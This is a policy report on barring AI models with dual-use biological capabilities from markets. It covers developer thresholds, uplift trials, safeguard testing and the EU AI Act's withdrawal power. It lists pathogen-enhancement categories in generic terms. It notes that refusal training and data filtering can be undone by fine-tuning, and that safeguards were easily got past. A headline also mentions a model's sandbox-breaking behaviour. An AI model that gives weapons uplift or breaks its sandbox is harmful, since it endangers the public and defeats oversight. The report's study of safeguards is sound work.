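# Restricting access to AI models with dual-use biological capabilities as a condition of market entry

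## What it means to exclude a model for its biological capabilities

When a regulator excludes an AI model for its biological capabilities, it bars the developer from offering the model in the country. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve medicine and research but could also help someone cause an outbreak or build a weapon. Exclusion usually applies at market entry, when a developer first offers the model to users in a jurisdiction by download, app, website or programming interface (the channel through which other software sends requests to a model). A regulator can also exclude a model that is already on offer.

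As of late 2026, no government appears to have excluded a model because of its biological capabilities. There are proposals to do so and laws that might permit it, and governments have cut off models for other reasons.

### Forms of exclusion

One of three ways a government can exclude models is to ban every model above a capability threshold, a level of ability that the rule states in advance. Developers already set such thresholds for themselves to decide when to add safeguards. Such a ban needs no separate decision about each model, but someone still has to measure each model's capabilities and report the results honestly, and often only the developer has the means to do so.

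A government can require approval before a model is released. The model then stays off the market until an authority has examined it, much as a new medicine does, so a slow review excludes it just as a refusal would. Alternatively, the government can let the model in and order its withdrawal later if tests or events reveal a danger. By then, hospitals and laboratories may have built the model into their work, which makes withdrawal more disruptive. The EU's AI Act includes a power to order such withdrawals for general-purpose models.

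These forms combine easily. A threshold can decide which models need approval, and an approval can lapse if later tests turn out badly.

The effect of an order to exclude a model depends on which government gives it. The government of a country where the developer offers the model (the host government) can do little more than close its own market. The government of the developer's own country (the home government) has jurisdiction over the company and can stop it from supplying the model to anyone, including foreign customers. The US order of June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came from a home government, because their developer, Anthropic, is American.

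China is preparing a more general rule of the same type. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 items to the country's list of controlled technologies, with 14 banned from export and 26 requiring a licence, and that exporters had to register any such export from the first day. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains that the draft would treat deploying a covered model overseas as an export. It would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The ministry cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems to justify the plan, but did not mention biological weapons, so the draft is evidence only about the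 legal means.

The proposal may have had effects abroad even as a draft. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive cyber capabilities after the proposal, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. The proposal may not have been the cause, since Beijing was sending other signals about AI risk in the same weeks. Still, users in other countries could not download the flagship model, and their governments had no part in the decision.

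### What kind of model, and how people reach it

Two kinds of model raise biological concerns. General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can answer questions about biology as well as do many other tasks. Biological design models learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins, is the best-known example. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) notes that design models cost little to train: about $10,000 of computing for RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, compared with a reported $63 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

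The burden on a regulator depends on how many developers a rule covers. A handful of companies build the leading general-purpose models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Of the leading tools that the analysis examined in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between how much a tool could aid misuse and how freely available it was.

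A general-purpose model can also operate a design model for a user who would not know how. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, lists this easier use of specialised tools as a main category of risk. A regulator who tests each model separately could pass both and miss what they can do together.

The other distinction concerns delivery. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, or switch the model off for a whole country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Chan and colleagues regard this as the decisive property because monitoring, revocation and output screening all require the developer to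 control the deployment, so they fail after an open release. A withdrawal order can take down the download page but can't remove the copies people already have.

A model with published weights is also easy to alter. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the case of Evo, a model that reads and writes DNA. Its makers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect people. This undid the precaution, although the viruses came from a benign family and nobody had bad intentions.

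### Help for whom, and with which safeguards

Regulators and developers measure a model's danger as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have, such as the internet. The amount of uplift depends on who the people are.

The evidence that language models help novices is stronger for biology tasks done on computers than for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues summarise a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks, though novices with access got somewhat further through them. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on computers, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The gap may exist partly because laboratory work takes manual skill that a chatbot can't supply, but wrong advice may also have contributed.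 An analysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Better models could remove that part of the obstacle, and models have improved a good deal since mid-2025.

Models can offer experts speed, breadth, and help when an experiment fails. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Chan and colleagues caution that such a score does not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish. Concern about design models has focused on experts from the outset. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors,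 such as state weapons programmes, and feared that the tools could enable pathogens more harmful than any possible without them. A threshold based only on whether a novice could succeed would not exclude a design model that is dangerous only in expert hands.

Exclusion also depends on what exactly the regulator tests, because a model may have a dangerous ability and refuse to use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates measures that limit what a model knows, such as filtering its training data, from measures that govern its behaviour or its users, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the ability in place, and further training can undo it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost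 all dangerous biology requests, the least cautious refused under 10%, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

It seems reasonable to judge a hosted model with its safeguards on, after a serious attempt to break them, because the developer can keep them in place. For an open-weight model, the relevant test is what it can do after someone removes the safeguards. Most biological design models have no refusals to test, because they process sequences and have no representation of what the user wants. In all these cases the surrounding software also matters, since a system that lets a model plan and call other tools can do more than the model alone.

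### Why biology

AI models can help with other crimes, and governments have so far moved faster on cyberattacks, but biology differs in three ways. A contagious disease crosses borders, so people in countries that never admitted the model also bear the risk. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. And most of the knowledge that would help an attacker is also used to make vaccines and treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that a model able to design a harmless virus to carry gene therapy could also design a more dangerous one that evades immunity. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant both to speed up the discovery of medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

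The first two features are reasons to act before release. The last gives a blunt exclusion a significant downside, because removing the danger from a model tends to remove some of its medical value.

Biological harm also takes longer to cause than cyber harm. A model that can write an attack on a computer network can often carry it out, whereas biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* concludes that policymakers may therefore find it hard to say what should count as dangerous. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments should guard the physical steps instead, because checks on DNA synthesis, equipment and materials depend much less on whether a model is open or closed, or on how well its safeguards hold.

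Bloomfield and colleagues considered that argument in 2024 and found it insufficient. No country then legally required DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and they thought determined people could evade screening even where it was compulsory. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. But researchers have also shown that the screening software of the time could miss proteins redesigned by AI. Revised software detected them much better, though the episode suggests that screening will need constant updating. Physical checks therefore reduce the value of excluding a model but do not eliminate it.

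### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to make market entry depend on a model's biological capabilities dates from the early 2020s, when two texts set out most of its parts.

In 2023, Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures for design models, including export control, which would in effect have restricted open release, and a licence to train or release certain high-risk models. Developers would earn the licence by showing that they followed set risk procedures or security standards. Neither measure reached the shortlist of seven promising ones. Moulange and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet tell harmful design models from permissible ones, and they warned that work might move to countries with laxer rules. They also noted that US and EU export rules exempted most software already available to the public. They preferred testing for dangerous capabilities and "structured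 access", in which the developer hosts the model and admits only authenticated users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) has since developed structured access into tiers.

A year later Bloomfield and colleagues went further and called for legislation giving a US federal agency authority to subject a narrow class of biological models to independent evaluation before release, and to impose safety measures if the results called for them. The class would include models trained with very large computing power (they suggested more than 10^26 operations) on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data, such as data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. Evaluators would set the thresholds in advance and use harmless stand-ins where a direct test was too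 risky.

The proposed consequences of a bad result were fairly mild. Officials would start from a presumption of openness and could limit access or require that users reach the model only through a programming interface. In practice that would exclude the open-weight version and admit a hosted one. The paper predicted that the biological models of 2024 would pass. It described the United States as the natural place to begin because all but two of the 20 models trained with the most computing power had a US author. The scheme was therefore mainly meant for a developer's home government, though the paper called for other countries to adopt compatible rules so that developers could not choose the country with the weakest ones.

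Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed general-purpose models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts, though the models probably still lacked critical weapon-making skills (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). The 2024 proposal had largely left general-purpose models aside. Mandatory testing now has support within the industry as well. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government agencies or third parties to test advanced models in general, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues still found no binding regime to verify who gets access to biological models.

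Any government that wanted to close the gap would have to settle three questions, and the answers differ across the cases in the following sections. The first is what triggers the exclusion, whether a test score, the computing power used in training, or an official's judgement of the danger. The second is whether the developer must show that its model is safe enough or the authority must show that it is not. The third is what happens if the developer ignores the order, or if it obeys and its users find another way to get access.

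## How a biological capability threshold is set and measured

A rule that excludes models above a capability threshold must specify which ability counts, how to test for it, and what result is too high. Developers have made the most progress on the first point. Several have written biological thresholds into their safety policies and add safeguards when a model crosses one. A regulator in need of a definition would probably start with these thresholds, although developers did not design them as grounds for a government to exclude models from its market.

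### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes CB-1 capabilities as "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons" and CB-2 capabilities as "relating to the synthesis of novel weapons". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) contain comparable levels, which the table paraphrases.

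| Developer | Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Help make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help make new ones |
| OpenAI | High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human involvement when connected to equipment |
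| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level for weapons uplift | Help people with low to medium resources in set scenarios, enough to add severe expected harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish known weapons from new ones. OpenAI's lower level covers people with little training who copy an existing weapon, and its higher level mostly covers experts who could make a worse one. Google's definition is based on expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try to cause it and on defences unrelated to the model. Two regulators could therefore test the same model, agree on what it can do, and still disagree about whether it meets Google's definition.

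OpenAI's text also sets a fixed baseline for measuring a model's help, namely the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. If the baseline were instead whatever people can use today, each new model would be judged only by its improvement on earlier models, and a series of small improvements could lead to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold. With a fixed baseline, however, a government could end up barring a model that adds nothing to what its residents can already download.

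Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, differed only modestly on these tests from the earlier Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and concluded that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. About two weeks later, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level set below its threshold.

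In several cases, developers have treated a model as having reached a threshold without establishing that it had. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and that it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. A developer can take this precaution because it leads only to some extra monitoring and refused requests. Exclusion from the market would deprive users of the whole model, so a regulator who borrowed the threshold might want firmer evidence than the developer needed.

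Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2025) quotes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, which rated a model Critical if it gave anyone meaningfully improved help to create a known threat. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped that clause and left help with known threats under High. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A law that barred "any model at CB-2" without defining the term would let Anthropic change what the law covers. Legislators could avoid this by writing the definition, as it stood on a given date, into the law.

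These definitions also lack a numerical threshold. Pannu and colleagues inferred one from Anthropic's 2024 documents: a 25% improvement over using Google alone on a set of advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, which Anthropic had not disclosed. The current levels depend on an overall judgement of many tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher result would have changed the answer. This weakness in a voluntary policy could be fatal to a rule excluding models from the market, because a developer appealing its exclusion would ask what result would have changed the decision.

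### A list of dangerous outcomes

A regulator could instead begin with the results that biologists already regard as dangerous. Pannu and colleagues took the categories that the US government uses to decide which laboratory experiments need special review, and matched each to a capability an AI model might have. Nine categories cover changes to pathogens and toxins in general: easier spread, greater virulence, toxicity or environmental stability, a wider range of hosts, escape from diagnostic tests, resistance to treatment, escape from existing immunity, and greater susceptibility in the exposed population. Four more concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Three involve making a human pathogen more dangerous, and the fourth covers recreating or obtaining one, including an eradicated one.

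A May 2025 paper proposes testing first for the pandemic-related capabilities on its list, because the harm from a toxin or a disease that does not spread has a natural limit. At the time, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the AI capabilities listed.

This approach has two advantages for a rule on market entry. First, it doesn't depend on who the user is, so it also covers design models that only experts could operate. Second, it doesn't rely on a list of named pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow, but modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, and a model might help with something that isn't on any list.

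The categories do not, however, specify a degree of capability. Vaccine researchers also want to predict how a virus might escape immunity, and a model that does this slightly better than existing software would fall into a category, though this would not be a plausible reason to exclude it. Pannu and colleagues accept that their list is generic and call for standard tests, with thresholds set in advance and an agreed response if a model crosses one. The responses they mention include limiting the model to particular users and sending it to the government for a review of risks and benefits.

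Design models are also difficult to test because checking whether a proposed sequence works normally requires making it in a laboratory, which is what the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators can use a harmless stand-in, but then they have to assume that success with the stand-in predicts success with the real thing. Other tests run entirely on a computer. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on genomes, adapted an existing benchmark of protein predictions to check what the model could do with dangerous viruses. Either way, the regulator needs a different test from the question sets used on chatbots. Computing power used in training, the other common trigger, is easier to measure but only indicates how large a training run was.

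### From question sets to expert exercises

Question sets are the cheapest form of evidence. An evaluator can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores. SecureBio combines several sets into one Bio Capabilities Index, and scores on it clearly rise from one generation of models to the next. But some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have trained them to refuse risky questions, so a regulator who saw only the score could mistake refusals for a lack of capability.

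Question sets are also hard to use in a legal dispute. If the evaluator publishes the questions, people can look up the answers, and developers may train their models on them. If the evaluator keeps them secret, a developer whose model has failed cannot check whether the questions were fair. Some companies have kept their own biosecurity tests private because the contents could be dangerous. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share tests with one another and with governments, which would help regulators but not the public.

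Even a fair score measures only the model's knowledge, so evaluators need to test people to find out what they can do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several language models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical training and could program but were new to biology, did the coding tasks, most of them doing one task each under one condition.

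The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices with models had a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, since the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the test questions online.

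The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so a model's score on a question set can overstate what a novice can do with it today. But people are still learning to use these systems, and a novice could gain more from the same model next year. A measurement made at market entry can therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

For higher thresholds, evaluators turn to experts, who either try to draw dangerous help out of a model (red-teaming) or use it on a demanding stand-in project. Anthropic took the second approach with Mythos 5.2. Passages from the company's report, quoted by thezvi, describe one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing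 the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although these numbers look like a large uplift. Anthropic found that the model helped a great deal with reading the literature and computation, but cited work that was only superficially relevant and overstated the novelty of minor variations. A rule based on time saved might exclude Mythos 5.2, but one based on whether the plan would work probably would not. The time savings are also estimates and self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

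Expert exercises test judgement over a whole project, which no question set does. But their results depend on a few people, and another panel of graders might reach a different verdict. They are therefore a reasonable basis for a company's decision about safeguards, but a government order that relied on them would be open to challenge.

### The laboratory trial

The most expensive test is a laboratory trial, and the largest public one is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Staff provided equipment and safety training but no instructions for the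 experiments. The five tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus, of a type used in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference far too small to support a conclusion. More of those with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models seem to have helped people get started and keep going, with little effect on how many finished.

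Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. The estimated uplift on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely.

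The trial would probably have missed a large effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the central tasks. At the much lower rates observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

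The transcripts suggest why the models did not help more. The models could give participants step-by-step instructions for routine work but often got specific DNA sequences and materials wrong, which fits the analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

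The trial's results could overstate or understate the risk from novices using AI models. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately, so the trial left out much of what would stop a novice in real life. But they had only four hours of training in how to use the models, which date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

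A regulator could not easily require a trial like this before every release. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results came out almost eight months after the work began. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before the last session. Requiring such a trial would keep each model off the market for most of a year, while relying on published trials would mean judging new models by the performance of old ones.

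### Applying a twofold rule

Suppose a government excluded any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of succeeding at a laboratory task. No government has such a rule, but it shows what the trial could support. The trial's best estimate is that the models multiply this chance by 1.42, which is too little to trigger the exclusion, but the interval extends to 2.62, so the data are too imprecise to clear the models.

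For the same models and the same trial, the result then depends on who has to prove what. If the authority must show with 95% confidence that the uplift is at least twofold, it fails because most of the interval lies below two, and the models stay on the market. If the developer must instead show with the same confidence that the uplift is less than twofold, it also fails because part of the interval lies above two, and the models are excluded.

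The required level of confidence matters almost as much. If the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve, the published interval implies a roughly 13% chance that the true uplift is two or more. (The same assumption gives an 85% chance of any benefit at all, very close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.) Under a standard of "more likely than not", the models would be admitted whoever had the burden of proof. If the developer had to show that the uplift was below two, the models would pass at 80% confidence but not at 95%. A government might well consider a 13% chance too high for pandemics, but it would have to write the stricter standard into the rule.

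Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence is collected. If the authority must prove danger, a small trial with a wide confidence interval favours the developer, which has little reason to pay for a larger one. If the developer must prove safety, a wide interval keeps its model off the market, so it has a strong reason to fund a trial of several hundred people. This is a reason to place the burden on the developer, but a small company or a university could not afford such a trial and would be kept off the market even if its model were harmless.

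The rule must also name the task. Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation, including several of the same models, and their whole interval for uplift lies above two. If the twofold rule applied to problems solved at a computer, it would exclude those models regardless of who had the burden of proof. If legislators wrote only "twofold uplift", evaluators could determine whether a model was excluded by choosing the test.

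A ratio can also mislead because its significance depends on the initial success rate. In the laboratory trial, doubling the internet group's success rate would have brought it to about 13%. If only one novice in a million could complete a task unaided, doubling that rate would change very little. A high initial rate is more worrying, because experts who already succeed half the time can at most double their success rate, even if a model lets them attempt something far worse. A rule could address both problems by setting a minimum success rate as well as a ratio, and by testing experts separately.

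### With or without safeguards

Any such rule must also specify whether evaluators test the model with its safeguards on. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A rule based on what the underlying model can do would treat them identically, but one based on what users receive could admit Fable and exclude Mythos.

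The two studies of novices also differ in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, so classifiers cannot explain why the models helped so little in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on computer tasks even with safeguards in place, and they report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use. Developers have added stricter safeguards since mid-2025, when those models were in use, but the finding shows why an evaluator should test whether safeguards work before giving the developer credit for them.

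A regulator needs to test the model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards measures the help the model could give if its safeguards failed or someone stole it. The test with safeguards measures the help an ordinary user can get. This second test matters mainly when the model scores high on the first, because the decision to admit it then depends entirely on the safeguards, which can change afterward.

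*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, to stop refusing harmless ones, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in early testing. When Fable blocks a biology request, a different model, Opus 5, answers instead, so an evaluator who tested only Fable would not know what the user receives.

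Anthropic says the safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. That may be true, because a classifier blocks less when it becomes more accurate. But a weaker classifier also blocks less, so the number of blocks doesn't show which change occurred. An approval based on safeguards would need to specify which changes require a new test, and the developer would have to report those changes.

The approval would also need to cover every way of accessing the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports from the company's own disclosure that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors. A regulator testing only the public product would have found the safeguards working and learned nothing about the contractors' access.

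To compare safeguards across companies, a regulator would have to use the same requests and settings for each. It would also have to include harmless requests, because a model that refused every question about biology would otherwise get the best score. SecureBio's BioTIER test, built along these lines, checks whether a model keeps declining dangerous requests when the user rewords or disguises them, and whether it still answers the harmless questions that researchers need to ask. A good result shows that the safeguards withstood the attempts in the test. People will keep trying new ones, so a regulator might reasonably treat the result as valid for only a limited period.

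### Who does the measuring

At present, developers do most of this testing themselves. They choose the tests, interpret the results, and decide whether their own model has crossed the threshold. Some invite outside evaluators, but the developer often sets the scope, and no rule obliges it to act on what they find.

SecureBio proposes three changes in US policy to prepare for what it calls a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model reaches dangerous biological capability as suddenly as Mythos seemed to in cybersecurity. First, it would give independent evaluators proper access. The federal government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and developers that submitted their models and dealt with the risks found would receive some protection from liability. Second, it would standardise the tests so that a score means the same thing for every model. A 2026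 Virginia law takes a small step in this direction by ordering a study of independent bodies to which developers could voluntarily submit their systems. Third, it would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

The purchasing condition would give developers a commercial reason to accept testing, but it would not keep a model off the private market. The liability protection is harder to judge because it might bring in companies that would otherwise refuse testing, but it might also shield a company whose model passed a poor test and later contributed to an attack. Much would depend on the quality of the tests, where the evidence is weakest.

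Even with standard tests and independent evaluators, the government would have to choose the score at which a model is excluded from the market. SecureBio leaves that choice to policymakers, along with who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

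## The EU power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves the European Commission, the EU's executive, to decide when a model must leave the market. The EU has not set a score that would require removal. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so the EU relies mainly on removing models already on the market. The power covers many kinds of danger, and biological weapons are one of those the Act's drafters had in mind.

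### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act calls a developer that offers a model in the EU the model's "provider". Its strictest duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. One example in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, is a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

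Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it by an individual decision. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), a tenth of the figure that Bloomfield and colleagues suggested for biological models in 2024. The Commission can change the Act's threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

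Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model is finished. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the claim. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

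To designate a model, the Commission must justify the decision itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the results of capability tests, and the type of input and output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example. Recital 111 also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which could include biological design models. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with fairly little computing power if its biological test results were alarming. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment only after six months and only for new reasons.

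This power applies only to general-purpose AI models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's wording leaves it unclear whether biological design models qualify.

### What providers must do

Classification does not keep a model off the market, but it brings extra duties. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists duties to report and address serious incidents and to ensure adequate cybersecurity.

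The article does not specify how much risk is too much. A provider can therefore lawfully offer a model that has crossed the company's own biological threshold, as long as its safeguards reduce the risk enough. First the provider and then the Commission judges whether the reduction is enough.

*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) states that the duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. Under Article 111(3), their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 93, which contains the power of withdrawal, makes no exception for these models, so the Commission might still be able to act against one that proved dangerous. The provider could reply that it had not yet broken any duty. The question will probably matter little for hosted models, since developers replace them often, but people can go on using an old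 open-weight model for years.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail on biological risk is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can rely on its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter names four risks that every signatory has to assess, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk includes both lowering the barriers for people who want to cause harm and increasing the harm they could do, so it applies to help for novices as well as experts.

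Each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must define risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explain how it will tell when a model has reached one. The biological thresholds that developers already use can serve as these tiers. The signatory then compares its test results with the criteria, allowing a margin for error, and commits to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory's options include holding the model back, restricting it, and withdrawing or recalling it.

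The Code thus asks a provider to keep its own model off the market in some circumstances. But a company with lenient criteria could release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back, and both would have followed the procedure. By the time they release a new model, signatories normally send a report on its risks to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The Office can object, but the provider does not have to wait for its reply before releasing the model.

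A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act. *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could include its own safety policy, for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers biological weapons.

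Signing also affects fines, because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets them. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but it leaves the signatory without its simplest proof of compliance.

### How the Commission investigates

The Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative or in response to an outside warning. The most important source of warnings is likely to be the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified as such. Companies that build products on a model can also complain through a Commission channel that opened in July 2026. A biosecurity laboratory that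 found a model giving dangerous help would have no right to complain this way unless it also sold a product based on the model, so it would probably take its findings to the panel or the AI Office informally.

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that providers must keep and anything else it needs to judge their compliance. In a biological case, it might ask for the results of tests on novices, the design of the safeguards, and records of attempts to break them. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers.

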